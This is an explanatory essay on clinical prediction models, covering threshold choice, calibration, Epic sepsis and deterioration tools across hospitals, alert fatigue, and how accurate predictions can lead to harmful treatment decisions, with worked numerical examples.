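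A pathologist who calls every borderline growth benign will miss some cancers and make dioxin look safer than it is. Calling them all malignant will make it look more dangerous than it is and may cause unnecessary regulation. Douglas argues that the pathologists had to weigh these consequences when they classified doubtful slides. She does not mean that they may see whatever they want, and she supports hiding from them which animals received the chemical where possible. This was not fully possible in this study because the higher doses had visibly damaged the liver.

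The same thing can happen with the labels for a medical model. Imagine 100 patients with similar scans, of whom 6 have clear cancers and 6 have borderline growths. A perfectly calibrated model will give each patient a 6% risk if pathologists label the borderline growths benign, and a 12% risk if they label them malignant. A surgeon with a 10% threshold would operate on none of the patients in the first case and all of them in the second, and could not tell from the risk score how the pathologists had labeled the borderline growths.

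Rudner's objection also applies when developers claim that a model is calibrated, because they base the claim on limited evidence. If 20 of 200 test patients with a predicted risk of 10% have the disease, the true rate could plausibly be from about 6% to 15%. Developers must also assume that future patients will resemble past ones. In *Machine Learning and the Ethics of Induction*, Ratti identifies the assumption that the world will not change drastically as a basic part of machine learning inference, and argues that such inference can involve values in unexpected ways. Jeffrey could answer that developers should report the uncertainty along with the estimate. They can, but someone still has to decide how much testing is enough before a hospital uses the model on patients.

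So the argument from inductive risk still applies to a model that outputs only probabilities, although less forcefully than to one that outputs classes. Doctors can choose their own thresholds for a probability but not the labels, which in the example above mattered as much as any threshold would.

### Harrell's case against classes

The biostatistician Frank Harrell wants medical software to report risks in most situations. In *Classification vs. Prediction* (2017), he calls classification a premature decision because it combines a prediction with a choice about what to do. The developers decide how bad each error is and assume that every user would agree. He compares this to a weather service that announces "it will rain today" instead of giving a probability. Carrying an umbrella is a slight nuisance, and he would like to weigh that himself against the chance of getting wet.

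Users can disagree widely. Suppose two women each have a 12% risk that an ovarian tumour is malignant. One regards a missed cancer as 19 times as bad as an unnecessary advanced operation, which gives her a threshold of 5%. The other hopes to have children, dreads the larger operation, and regards a missed cancer as 5 times as bad, which gives her a threshold of about 17%. Knowing the risk, they would reasonably choose different operations. A classifier with a 10% threshold would put both in the "malignant" class. *In Machine Learning Predictions for Health Care the Confusion Matrix* (2018), a post on Harrell's website, points out that a research paper's author does not know the patients' real preferences.

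Harrell rejects doctors' common argument that they need a yes or no because they must either treat or not. When the risk is in the middle of the range, the best decision is often to get more information. A doctor can start a drug at a low dose and adjust the dose later. Surgeons cannot reverse an operation, but they and their patients can choose its timing. If a binary choice is unavoidable, he thinks people should make it at the point of care, where they know what is at stake. A predicted probability also lets them see how likely they are to be wrong. If they leave a patient with a 10% risk untreated, there is a 10% chance that this is a mistake.

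Doctors may also know things that the model does not. *Calibration is sometimes sufficient for trusting predictions* (2024) warns that calibration is enough for good decisions only in a restricted sense. For example, a model might give each of 100 patients a risk of 8%. That is correct on average if the risk is 24% for the 20 patients who have a symptom the model doesn't use and 4% for the other 80. With a treatment threshold of 10%, a doctor who follows the model will treat nobody, but one who asks about the symptom will treat the 20. This adjustment is harder when the output is "low risk" instead of "8%", because the doctor can't tell how close the patient was to the threshold.

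Harrell accepts sorting into classes when there is one right answer and repeated attempts would almost always find it, as when software reads printed letters. Predicting death or disease is different, because two patients with identical records can have different outcomes. Some medical images fall between these cases. A chest drain on an X-ray is either there or not, but experts can disagree about what they see on the same slide, as they did with the rat livers.

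### Why hospitals still ask for a yes or no

Harrell's argument works best when a doctor and a patient have time to discuss one decision, but hospitals also use classifiers where nobody has that time. In the test at Mass General Brigham, Epic's sepsis model scored patients every 15 minutes during nearly 200,000 visits. Even if the average visit lasted only four hours, the model would have produced more than three million scores in six months. No doctor could consider them one at a time, so something has to determine which scores interrupt a nurse.

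An alert of this kind directs a doctor's attention to a patient and need not determine the treatment. A hospital can choose the alert threshold and still show the doctor the patient's risk (if the score is a real probability), so the doctor and patient can apply their own threshold for antibiotics. This would meet most of Harrell's objection, but it fails for patients below the alert threshold, whose doctors may never look at the score.

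Limited capacity also pushes hospitals towards classes, because if a programme has 300 places, someone has to decide who gets them. Harrell points out that marketers with a fixed budget do this without a classifier. They rank customers and contact the most promising first until the money runs out. A hospital could rank its patients by risk in the same way, but the number of places would then determine the lowest risk that qualifies, and the managers who set the budget would in effect decide how many sick patients the programme misses.

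Probabilities can also be hard to communicate. Some patients with brain injuries do not respond outwardly to spoken commands, but their brain activity indicates that they are responsive. Researchers have used machine learning to detect this activity in electrical recordings from the scalp, but a large share of the positive results are false. Birch (2023), in *Medical AI, Inductive Risk, and the Communication of Uncertainty*, argues that telling families this share directly does not solve the problem, because it may confuse, alarm and mislead them. He proposes a procedure that would produce a probability for the individual patient, rather than a plain yes or no, in a form that doctors can explain clearly.

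The format experts must report in can force them to make a value judgement. Steele defends a version of Rudner's conclusion on such practical grounds in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*. She writes about scientists who advise governments, but developers are in a similar position when a hospital asks them to report risk as "low", "medium" or "high". They may have good probability estimates, but they still have to decide where "medium" begins.

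### Who decides in practice

The answer varies with the product. Experts recommend the 10% threshold for ADNEX, and the American cholesterol guideline recommends risk cut-offs for drug treatment, but a doctor and patient can depart from these recommendations. The health systems that used the cost-predicting algorithm admitted the highest-scoring patients automatically and let doctors decide about the next group.

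IDx-DR, the software that checks for diabetic retinopathy, leaves clinics and patients much less room to decide how many errors are acceptable. It gives the clinic one of two results, each with advice, so its threshold also determines how many people with the disease are told they can wait 12 months. Based on the confidence interval for sensitivity in its trial, the software could miss as many as 18 of every 100 people with the target condition. A patient who is especially afraid of losing her sight can't ask for a more cautious threshold, although she can ask for a full eye examination.

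For devices like this one, manufacturers and regulators make the decision together. The FDA specifies what the manufacturer must measure, and international regulators advise manufacturers to set the required performance during planning. Setting the requirements early keeps a manufacturer from choosing them to fit its results. Minimum requirements still leave part of the question open, as two hypothetical devices show. Both meet a requirement of at least 85% sensitivity and 80% specificity, and each checks 1,000 people, 200 of whom have the disease.

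| | Sensitivity | Specificity | Missed cases | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Device A | 95% | 81% | 10 | 152 |
| Device B | 86% | 95% | 28 | 40 |

Device A misses 18 fewer people and raises 112 more false alarms. It is better if a missed case is more than about six times as bad as a false alarm, and worse otherwise. A regulator that checked only the two minimums would approve both devices, and would leave the manufacturer that chose the threshold or the clinic that chose the device to decide how much worse a missed case is.

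Rudner thought that scientists who make such judgements unconsciously leave an essential part of their method out of control, and he wanted them to be precise about them. A manufacturer could follow that advice by publishing how much worse it considered a missed case than a false alarm when it set its threshold, along with the rule its experts used to label borderline cases. A clinic that considered missed cases more serious than the manufacturer did would then know to be more careful with negative results.

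## Why does the same threshold behave differently in different hospitals?

Hospitals often adopt a classifier with a threshold chosen elsewhere. The same threshold can then produce different errors, because the errors depend on who the patients are and how staff work. The measured error rate also depends on how evaluators count. Epic's sepsis models are a well-documented example, since hundreds of American hospitals use them and several research groups have tested them independently.

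### The Michigan test of the first version

In the Michigan test of the first version described earlier, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) studied 38,455 hospitalisations, 6.6% of which involved sepsis, and counted a patient as flagged once the score reached 6. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) lists the results as a sensitivity of 33%, a specificity of 83% and a PPV of 12%. The model therefore missed 67% of sepsis cases, or about 1,700 patients, while raising alerts in about 18% of hospitalisations.

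Epic objected to both the threshold and the definition of sepsis. It argued that the researchers had set a low threshold, which might suit a team that wants to check many patients, and that a higher one would give ward doctors and nurses fewer false alarms. The right threshold does depend on who receives the alerts. But a higher threshold would flag fewer patients, so the model would have missed at least 67% of the cases, and the AUROC of 0.63 does not depend on the threshold. The dispute over the definition is harder to settle because the two sides had labelled their sepsis cases differently.

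Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues later tested the same version at Michigan, again with a threshold of 6, on 77,582 admissions. The AUROC was almost the same, at 0.62, but the PPV was 8% instead of 12%. Sepsis was less common in this group, at 4.9%. If sensitivity and specificity had stayed at their 2021 values, the lower prevalence alone would have reduced the PPV to about 9%, so it explains most of the drop. Patel and colleagues use these two results to show that one threshold can perform differently at different sites. The example is better than they suggest, because both results come from the same institution.

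### The same score in two groups of patients

Patel and colleagues combined 22 independent studies of Epic's prediction tools, covering more than 2.3 million patients at 34 sites. The table shows the five tools that had more than one study. The range covers results from individual sites or patient groups.

| Tool | Studies | Combined AUROC | Lowest and highest | Epic's own figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
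| Deterioration Index | 7 | 0.79 | 0.63 to 0.85 | 0.80 |
| Sepsis Model, first version | 3 | 0.65 | 0.54 to 0.72 | 0.76 to 0.83 |
| Unplanned readmission | 5 | 0.70 | 0.51 to 0.76 | 0.73 |
| End-of-Life Care Index | 3 | 0.76 | 0.71 to 0.82 | 0.89 |
| Missed appointments | 2 | 0.62 | 0.58 to 0.65 | 0.77 |

The Deterioration Index, which predicts transfer to intensive care or death, did about as well as Epic had reported, but the sepsis, readmission and end-of-life tools did clearly worse. For every tool, Patel and colleagues attribute at least 93% of the variation between results to real differences rather than chance. With samples this large, even small differences would produce a high percentage, so the ranges are more informative. A hospital considering the first sepsis model could not have known from the average of 0.65 whether to expect 0.54 or 0.72.

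The End-of-Life Care Index is the clearest example of how the same threshold can behave differently in different populations. Two groups of researchers tested it at a threshold of 45, one in patients with metastatic cancer at Stanford and the other in people aged 65 or over in the southeastern United States.

| | Metastatic cancer | Aged 65 or over |
|---|---|---|
| Had the predicted outcome | 23.2% | 2.7% |
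| Sensitivity | 63% | 23% |
| Specificity | 70% | 98% |
| PPV | 38% | 22% |

Adjusting the Stanford results for prevalence alone gives a PPV of about 5.5% for the second column, a quarter of the real figure. The adjustment assumes that sensitivity and specificity stay the same, but both changed a great deal. Patients with metastatic cancer are so ill that even many of those who survive the year score above 45. Few healthy older people score that high, but most older people who die don't either.

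Patel and colleagues recommend that each hospital set its own threshold according to net benefit. They also recommend running a tool silently first, so that staff can see how it performs before anyone acts on it. Epic replied that most of the studies had tested first-generation models, according to TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance*. A spokesperson said that the current sepsis model can be adapted to each site, and that Epic already advises its customers to validate tools locally.

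### The second version in four health systems

*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, the independent test that Epic cited in its reply, covers 227,091 visits to four health systems between 2023 and 2025. By the Sepsis-3 definition, 3.3% of the visits involved sepsis. Michigan and Oregon Health & Science University (OHSU) each contributed one large hospital that treats complex cases. Emory contributed six academic and community hospitals in Georgia, and MetroHealth one hospital in Cleveland that serves many people with little or no insurance. Each system had adapted the model to its own past patients before switching it on.

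To compare the sites fairly, the researchers looked for the score at which the model caught 60% of sepsis cases in each one.

| | Michigan | OHSU | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Visits with sepsis | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| Score that gives 60% sensitivity | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Specificity at that score | 83% | 88% | 94% | 96% |
| PPV at that score | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
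| False positives per 1,000 visits (calculated) | 163 | 112 | 58 | 39 |

The new version did better than the old one at every site. On the same visits, the old version's AUROC was between 0.65 and 0.84, and its PPV at 60% sensitivity was between 7% and 14%. The new version remained useful when the researchers ignored every score that came after a clinician had ordered antibiotics, a lactate test or a culture. Its AUROC was then 0.80 to 0.90, and its correct alerts typically came 1.4 to 7.1 hours before the clinician acted.

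These results may make the model look slightly better than it is, because staff could see the alerts. An alert can prompt a doctor to order a culture and antibiotics, and Sepsis-3 counts those orders as evidence of infection, so a false alarm can help create the sepsis label that causes it to be scored as correct. The researchers found no significant change in the rate of sepsis after the new model arrived, which suggests this did not happen often.

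Prevalence explains only part of the variation in PPV. Michigan and Emory had similar rates of sepsis, but Emory's PPV was nearly twice as high because its false-positive rate was 6%, compared with 17% at Michigan. OHSU had twice as many false positives per 1,000 visits as Emory but matched its PPV because it also had many more patients with sepsis.

### What happens if a hospital copies a threshold

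Suppose Michigan adopted Emory's threshold of 37. A threshold of 14 catches only 60% of Michigan's cases, and the higher threshold would catch fewer. If sensitivity had dropped to 30% (an invented figure), the model would have flagged about 400 of the 1,345 patients with sepsis in the study's four months at Michigan, instead of about 800. Staff might mistake the change for an improvement, because they would get fewer alerts and a larger share of them would probably be correct.

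If Emory copied Michigan's threshold of 14, it would catch more than 60% of its cases but raise more false alarms. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, report that Epic, the supplier, recommended a threshold of 25 for initial evaluation. That threshold would also give different results across hospitals, missing more than 40% of cases at Michigan and fewer than 40% at the other three systems.

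These results differ partly because the four systems used different versions of the model. Each had adapted it to local records, so a score of 30 in Ann Arbor and a score of 30 in Cleveland come from different calculations. Adaptation is meant to improve accuracy, and it gives hospitals no reason to expect their thresholds to match. Patel and colleagues note that Epic recommends using at least 35,000 hospital or emergency visits to adapt the model, which a small hospital might take years to accumulate.

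The patients differed too. At Emory, 71.5% of sepsis cases began in the emergency department, compared with 38.9% at Michigan. Sepsis is probably easier to recognise in someone who arrives with an infection than in someone who has been in hospital for a week with failing kidneys. The model did worse at the two sites that treated only complex cases, where a larger share of sepsis cases began later in the stay.

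Long stays also create more opportunities for a false alarm. The researchers counted a patient as flagged if any score passed the threshold, and the median patient had 93 scores at Michigan and 11 at MetroHealth. If each score had an independent 0.2% chance of wrongly passing the threshold, 17% of patients with 93 scores would get at least one false alarm, compared with 2% of patients with 11. A patient's successive scores resemble each other, so the real effect is weaker but in the same direction.

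Matching sensitivity across sites doesn't make their thresholds equally good. At 60% sensitivity, Michigan had nearly seven false positives for every case found, and Emory had three. If both sites weighed missed cases against false alarms in the same way, they would probably want different sensitivities.

### Patients the model could not score

The figures for the second version leave out some patients with sepsis. Epic advises hospitals to disregard scores from the first hour unless a complete blood count result is available, because early scores without one are unreliable. The researchers therefore excluded patients who met the sepsis criteria in the first hour without a blood count. They made up 9.8% of sepsis cases at Emory, 15.4% at OHSU, 20.0% at MetroHealth and 30.1% at Michigan. The proportion depends partly on how quickly a hospital can take and process blood.

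This exclusion is fair in a test of how well the scores predict sepsis, but a hospital also needs to know how many of its sepsis patients will trigger a warning. If the excluded patients counted as missed, sensitivity at the same thresholds would fall from 60% to about 54% at Emory and 42% at Michigan. The harm may be smaller than those figures imply. Meeting Sepsis-3 normally requires a culture and antibiotics, so doctors probably already suspected an infection in many of these patients without the model's help.

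### Counting patients or counting scores

A model that produces a new score every 15 minutes can be evaluated per patient or per score. For example, one patient might never develop sepsis but have a score that passes the threshold ten times over five days. Another patient's score might pass it four times on his first day and once more on his third, six hours before sepsis begins.

Suppose a model raises ten alerts for a patient who never develops sepsis and five for a patient who does, with only one of those five in the eight hours before onset. An evaluator who counts patients, and looks only at the eight hours before onset for those with sepsis, records one false positive and one true positive, for a positive predictive value (PPV) of 50%. An evaluator who counts alerts, and checks whether sepsis followed each one within eight hours, records 14 false positives and one true positive, for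 a PPV of 7%. The first method counts the first patient's ten alerts as one false positive and ignores the second patient's four early alerts.

Tuttle and colleagues compared both methods on real data from 31,951 hospitalisations at three hospitals near Boston. Sepsis occurred in 1,049 of those hospitalisations. Staff could not see the scores, and the hospitals had not adapted the model to their own patients. The threshold was 25.

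| | By patient | By prediction |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.86 | 0.62 |
| PPV | 14.5% | 4% |
| False alerts for each true one | 6 | 24 |

For the second column, they checked each patient every hour, starting two hours after admission. They took the highest score from the previous two hours and looked for sepsis in the next eight.

Counting by patient arguably makes a model look better than it is. To decide which scores to use, the evaluator has to know when sepsis began, but a nurse looking at an alert doesn't know whether or when it will begin. Patients without sepsis also have less time to trigger a false alarm because they tend to go home sooner, after a median of 4.7 hours compared with 6.8 days for those with sepsis.

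The drop to an AUROC of 0.62 probably overstates the problem. Tuttle and colleagues calculated performance hour by hour and averaged the results, which left out any accuracy the model gained from sepsis being more common soon after arrival. The four-system study also counted individual scores but pooled them, and its AUROCs for sepsis within four hours were 0.75 to 0.86. Those hospitals had also adapted the model, so we cannot tell how much of the difference comes from the method of calculation.

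How far ahead the evaluator looks for sepsis also matters. This table, from the four-system study, shows how many scores were above the threshold for each one that was followed by sepsis within the stated time.

| Sepsis within | Michigan | OHSU | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 hours | 69 | 60 | 24 | 43 |
| 12 hours | 35 | 26 | 22 | 21 |
| The rest of the stay | 8 | 4 | 7 | 4 |

Which row applies depends on what staff do after an alert. If a nurse must go to the bedside immediately, the first row is closest to the nurse's experience. If the hospital adds the patient to a list for closer monitoring, the last row is more relevant, and four to eight checks for each case may be acceptable. Counting by patient is reasonable when a hospital acts only once per stay.

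### Too many alerts

Alert burden is the number of alerts that staff have to deal with. If most alerts are false, staff may start to ignore them, including the true ones. This is called alert fatigue, and it would reduce a model's sensitivity in practice without changing its confusion matrix. Tuttle and colleagues think that 24 false alerts for each true one would probably be unsustainable. This is a prediction, because nobody in their hospitals could see the alerts. The four-system study did not measure whether staff ignored theirs.

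Hospitals often respond with a silencing rule, which blocks further alerts about a patient for some hours after the first. This removes repeated alerts but doesn't make the model better at distinguishing sick patients from well ones. DIHI, Duke University's health innovation institute, describes a system for detecting deterioration that pauses notifications for six hours. In the four-system study, a simulated eight-hour rule greatly reduced the number of alerts, but most of the remaining alerts were still false.

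An eight-hour minimum between alerts can also suppress an important one. Suppose a patient triggers an alert at 6 a.m., and a nurse checks her and finds nothing wrong. Her score rises again at 11 a.m., and sepsis begins at 3 p.m. The next alert cannot come before 2 p.m., so her clinicians lose three hours of warning. Dutta and colleagues cite research in which each hour's delay in treating sepsis was associated with a 4% increase in mortality.

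The timing of alerts makes this more likely. In the Boston data, 13.6% of predictions in the first two hours reached the threshold, compared with 1.7% to 2.9% later. But 72% of sepsis cases began in the first 12 hours. A false alarm on arrival could therefore suppress further alerts for much of the period when sepsis is most likely to begin.

When Tuttle and colleagues simulated eight hours of silence, the AUROC fell from 0.62 to 0.53, close to chance. Some of that fall may come from how predictions were counted. If a patient gets a correct alert at 9 a.m. and develops sepsis at 3 p.m., the silent hours in between may count as missed predictions, even though the nurse already has the warning. The result gives hospitals good reason to test a silencing rule together with the threshold, but it doesn't prove that silenced alerts are useless to patients.

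A hospital can also change who receives the alerts, as RWJBarnabas Health, a group of hospitals in New Jersey, did with Epic's Deterioration Index. Becker's Hospital Review reports that a committee checked how often alerts fired and whether they fired for the right patients, then adjusted the system because it was too sensitive. Scores of 60 or more became red alerts, which go to the rapid response team (critical care staff who visit deteriorating patients on ordinary wards) but not to the bedside nurse or the patient's main doctor.

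### An alert system associated with fewer deaths

In July 2026, NEJM AI published a study of 23,132 high-risk patients in 11 RWJBarnabas Health hospitals (RWJBarnabas Health, 2026). After the hospitals introduced the alerts, deaths among these patients fell from 23.1% to 18.6%. Rapid response teams visited patients in 37.5% of stays, up from 25.3%, while transfers to intensive care did not significantly increase (Rutgers Health, *RWJBarnabas Health and Rutgers Researchers Find AI Tool Helps Detect Patients*). Cheng (2026), in *Artificial intelligence (AI)-triggered rapid response notifications were associated with lower mortality*, rates the evidence as level 2, or "good".

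A before-and-after study can show that deaths fell by more than chance would likely explain, and researchers can adjust for recorded differences between the two groups of patients. Here the odds of death fell by 24% in the raw data and by 18% after adjustment, so measured differences between the patients seem to account for about a quarter of the improvement. On the adjusted figure, mortality would have fallen from 23.1% to about 19.8%, or about 33 fewer deaths for every 1,000 high-risk patients.

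The design cannot rule out simultaneous changes, such as better staffing or a milder infection season. The group of high-risk patients might also have changed. The Deterioration Index uses nursing assessments, and if staff recorded these more often after their training, more patients with mild illness might have briefly reached 60. Suppose 231 of 1,000 high-risk patients died before the change. Adding 242 milder cases, all of whom survived, would lower mortality to 18.6% without saving anyone. Risk adjustment should remove some of this effect, but only as far as the records capture how ill the patients were.

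Mortality did not clearly change among patients just below the threshold, although a general improvement in care should have helped them too. This makes it more plausible that the alerts, or what the teams did in response, contributed to the fall in mortality. The evidence is weaker than a randomised trial would give, because fewer patients below the threshold die, so a modest improvement among them could easily go undetected.

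The researchers credit the whole programme, including staff education, greater awareness and the automatic notifications. Another hospital that copied the threshold of 60 without the response team would have little reason to expect the same result.

*Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration* (2024) provides better evidence of cause because it compared patients who scored just above and just below the alert threshold, using the same index on four wards of one academic hospital. These patients are usually about equally ill, but only those above the threshold trigger an alert, so a sudden difference in outcomes at the threshold is likely to come from the alert and the care that follows it. Among 9,938 patients, the intervention was associated with a 10.4-percentage-point reduction in a combined outcome of rapid response calls, transfers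 to intensive care and cardiac or respiratory arrests.

That estimate applies to patients close to the threshold, and patients with much higher scores might benefit more or less. Its bad outcomes also include rapid response calls, which the New Jersey programme aimed to increase. Both studies' results favour alerts, but a hospital that wanted to repeat their success would first have to decide whether an alert should bring the rapid response team to the bedside or help ward staff act early enough that the team isn't needed.

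## How can an accurate prediction lead to a harmful treatment decision?

Doctors give more care to patients who seem sicker, and that care affects who survives. A model trained on past records therefore predicts what happens to patients under the care that doctors were already giving. If a hospital uses the prediction to change that care, the prediction may become inaccurate, or it may stay accurate because the change harmed the patients who were predicted to do worst.

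### Pneumonia patients with asthma

In the mid-1990s, a large research project tested whether machine learning could help decide which pneumonia patients to admit to hospital. The models estimated each patient's probability of death. Doctors would admit high-risk patients and treat low-risk ones at home, which costs less and is safer for people who don't need hospital care. According to Caruana (2017), who worked on the project, low-risk patients would get antibiotics and advice to call if they did not feel better.

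One of the programs expressed what it had learned as rules, one of which was that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of death. Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015), in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, explain that this was true in the training data. Doctors knew that asthma made pneumonia more dangerous, so they usually sent these patients straight to intensive care. The treatment worked so well that their death rate was lower than that of pneumonia patients in general. According to *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, people with asthma have less risk only if doctors treat them quickly and aggressively.

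A correct prediction could lead doctors to send the wrong patient home. In the following example, which uses invented figures, doctors choose between hospital and home for patients who differ only in whether they have asthma.

| | Treated in hospital now | Risk of death in hospital | Risk of death at home | Risk in the records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asthma | 95% | 5% | 25% | 6% |
| No asthma | 20% | 4% | 9% | 8% |

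The last column is an average of the two risks, weighted by how many patients receive each kind of care:

risk in the records = (share in hospital × risk in hospital) + (share at home × risk at home)

A perfectly calibrated model would give the asthma patients a risk of 6% and the others 8%. If the hospital classed everyone below 7% as low risk and sent them home, deaths among 1,000 asthma patients would rise from 60 to 250. No threshold would let the hospital admit the asthma patients without also admitting the others, because the model ranks the two groups in the wrong order for this decision.

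None of this happened to real patients. The project's most accurate models were neural networks, which had an AUROC of 0.86 on one dataset, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, a simpler equation with one weight for each input. The researchers assumed that the networks had also learned the asthma pattern, and decided not to use them on patients. Logistic regression had learned it too, but the researchers could find the weight for asthma and change it. They could have corrected the networks for asthma as well, but they worried that the networks might have learned similar patterns that nobody had noticed. For example, if pregnant women with pneumonia also received aggressive treatment, a network might have learned that pregnancy lowers the risk and recommended keeping them out of hospital.

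### The outcome in the records and the outcome doctors want

Tal (2023), in *Target specification bias, counterfactual prediction, and algorithmic fairness in healthcare*, uses the asthma case to define a general problem called target specification bias, which arises when the label does not match what decision makers mean by the outcome they want to predict. The label in the pneumonia data was actual death, but the doctors wanted to know each patient's risk of death if everyone received the same care. This is a counterfactual outcome, one that would occur under conditions that may differ from the real ones.

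The pneumonia labels contained no obvious mistakes, since the deaths had been counted correctly. Tal distinguishes this bias from the use of a proxy label such as cost, which developers can replace with a label closer to illness. Actual death and death under equal care are the same outcome under different conditions. Choosing a better label cannot fully solve the problem, because no hospital can record what would have happened under equal care to patients it did not treat equally.

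Collecting more data from the same hospital does not help either, because its doctors still treat asthma patients differently. With 1,000 asthma patients in the invented example, the 95% confidence interval around the 6% risk would be about 4.5% to 7.5%. With 100,000, it would be about 5.9% to 6.1%. The estimate becomes more precise but no closer to the 25% risk at home. Comparing the hospital's records with those from one that treated asthma patients less intensively could reveal a discrepancy.

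Diagnoses can have the same problem. Tal gives the example of a skin cancer classifier trained on biopsy results. Doctors in the United States typically diagnose Black patients at a later stage, so the data may contain few examples of early cancer in these patients. A model can correctly predict who will receive a diagnosis under current practice and still miss some patients who have cancer.

Tal recommends borrowing a solution from the science of measurement. The official definition of the second refers to an undisturbed caesium atom, a condition no laboratory can achieve, so physicists estimate how far each atomic clock departs from that ideal and include the remaining doubt in its stated uncertainty. Developers would similarly report a model's accuracy relative to the counterfactual outcome, with a margin for what they do not know. The comparison is imperfect because physicists can vary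 the density of the atoms in a clock and work out what would happen at zero density, whereas doctors cannot withhold care from asthma patients to see how many die.

Developers also have to specify what "the same care" means. In the table, people with asthma have a slightly higher risk than the others if everyone goes to hospital (5% versus 4%) and a much higher risk if everyone stays at home (25% versus 9%). Doctors deciding whom to admit need to know both the risk in hospital and the risk at home.

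### How a pessimistic prediction comes true

If the hospital had sent its asthma patients home, the deaths would have contradicted the model's predictions. A model can also cause harm that makes its predictions look better. Van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, worked out when this happens in a deliberately simple setting:

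- Patients differ in one yes-or-no feature, the treatment is either given or not, and the outcome either happens or doesn't.
- Before the hospital adopts the model, doctors treat everyone or treat no one.
- Afterwards, they treat only patients whose predicted probability of the outcome is above a threshold, so treatment changes for one group and stays the same for the other.
- The mix of patients stays the same.

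Under one set of definitions, a model is self-fulfilling if its AUROC stays the same or rises after a hospital adopts it, and harmful if one group's outcomes get worse.

One example is radiotherapy for people with end-stage cancer. Because the treatment has side effects, a hospital wants to give it to fewer people. It decides to keep treating those who are likely to live longest, and builds a model that uses the tumour's growth rate to predict whether a patient will survive six months. Patients with fast-growing tumours tend to die sooner, so the hospital stops treating them. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so these were the patients the radiotherapy was helping.

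The survival figures below are invented, because van Amsterdam and colleagues give none for this example. There are 100 patients of each type, and radiotherapy has no effect on slow-growing tumours.

| | Slow-growing | Fast-growing | All survivors | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before: everyone treated | 60 survive | 40 survive | 100 | 0.60 |
| After: only slow-growing treated | 60 survive | 20 survive | 80 | 0.71 |

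The new policy causes 20 more deaths, yet the AUROC rises. The 2023 preprint shows that with a single yes-or-no feature, the AUROC is the average of sensitivity and specificity. Survival is the positive outcome here, so sensitivity is the share of survivors who had slow-growing tumours. It rises from 60% (60 of 100) to 75% (60 of 80). Specificity is the share of deaths that occurred in patients with fast-growing tumours, and it rises from 60% (60 of 100) to 67% (80 of 120). The AUROC therefore rises from 0.60 to about 0.71. The model already ranked patients with fast-growing tumours as less likely to survive. Withholding their treatment widened the survival gap between the two groups, which made the ranking more accurate.

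A model's AUROC can fall because doctors used its predictions to prevent illness. Suppose nobody takes a preventive drug, and a model identifies 1,000 people with a 20% risk of a heart attack and 1,000 with a 5% risk. Doctors then give the drug to the first group, which halves their risk and prevents 100 heart attacks. The two groups' risks are now closer together, so the AUROC falls from 0.67 to 0.59. A hospital that judged the model by its AUROC might withdraw it, even though its predictions had helped doctors prevent those heart attacks.

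In this simple setting, anyone who knows the earlier policy and what the model predicts can tell what a change in the AUROC means.

| Model predicts | Doctors now treat | Earlier policy | If AUROC rises | If AUROC falls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survival | Those most likely to survive | Treat everyone | Harm | Benefit |
| Survival | Those most likely to survive | Treat no one | Benefit | Harm |
| Heart attack | Those at highest risk | Treat everyone | Benefit | Harm |
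| Heart attack | Those at highest risk | Treat no one | Harm | Benefit |

This table does not include the model's accuracy on past data. A high AUROC before adoption, even in an independent test at another hospital, does not guarantee that the treatment policy will help patients.

Van Amsterdam and colleagues also ran simulations over a range of treatment effects. Harmful self-fulfilling policies appeared even when the effects were not extreme, and some of these policies raised the AUROC by more than 0.1. Harmful policies also appeared when the treatment helped one group and harmed the other. The simulations show that the problem can arise without unusual conditions, but they don't show how often it occurs because they used no patient data.

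### A model that stays calibrated

In the radiotherapy example, checking calibration would reveal the change, because the model predicted that 40% of patients with fast-growing tumours would survive and only 20% did. More generally, Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that if a model is calibrated on past data and remains calibrated after doctors start to act on it, then acting on it has not changed how often the predicted outcome occurs in either group.

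The reasoning is short. Write treatment as 1 and no treatment as 0. For each group,

change in survival = (new treatment − old treatment) × effect of treatment

For fast-growing tumours, the survival rate changes by (0 − 1) × 20 percentage points, a fall of 20 points. A model calibrated on past data predicts the old survival rate, so it matches the new rate only if the change is zero. That happens only if patients get the same treatment as before or the treatment doesn't affect survival.

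Such a model can sometimes be useful for treatment decisions, although they conclude that it is useless. Suppose the hospital had stopped radiotherapy for the slow-growing tumours instead. Survival would have stayed at 60% and 40%, so the model would have remained calibrated, and 100 people would have avoided side effects from a treatment that did nothing for them, which was the hospital's aim. The proof covers only the outcome the model predicts, and a policy can improve other outcomes.

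A model can become poorly calibrated after adoption because outcomes improved or because they worsened, and the direction of the error shows which. The heart attack model would overestimate risk in the treated group because the drug had worked. The usual response to poor calibration is to retrain the model, which could make matters worse in the radiotherapy example. A model retrained on the new records would predict 20% survival for patients with fast-growing tumours. It would be calibrated again, with an AUROC of 0.71, and the lower prediction would seem to strengthen the case for withholding treatment. The new records would include no such patients who had been treated, so they could not show that radiotherapy helps.

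### What the proofs leave out

The proofs assume that the model uses one feature with two values, that all patients were previously treated the same way, and that doctors follow the threshold exactly. Most clinical models use many features, and most doctors already treat some patients differently from others, so the proofs do not cover these situations. They also do not cover the pneumonia data, because doctors already gave asthma patients more care. Van Amsterdam and colleagues leave these extensions to later work, along with harm to groups defined by a variable the model does not use.

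Such hidden groups could weaken the result on calibration. Suppose the model gives 100 patients a 40% chance of survival, and they all lose a treatment that had been helping 50 of them and harming the other 50 equally. Survival could fall to 30% in the first group and rise to 50% in the second. The average would still be 40%, so the model would look calibrated even though losing the treatment had harmed half of the patients.

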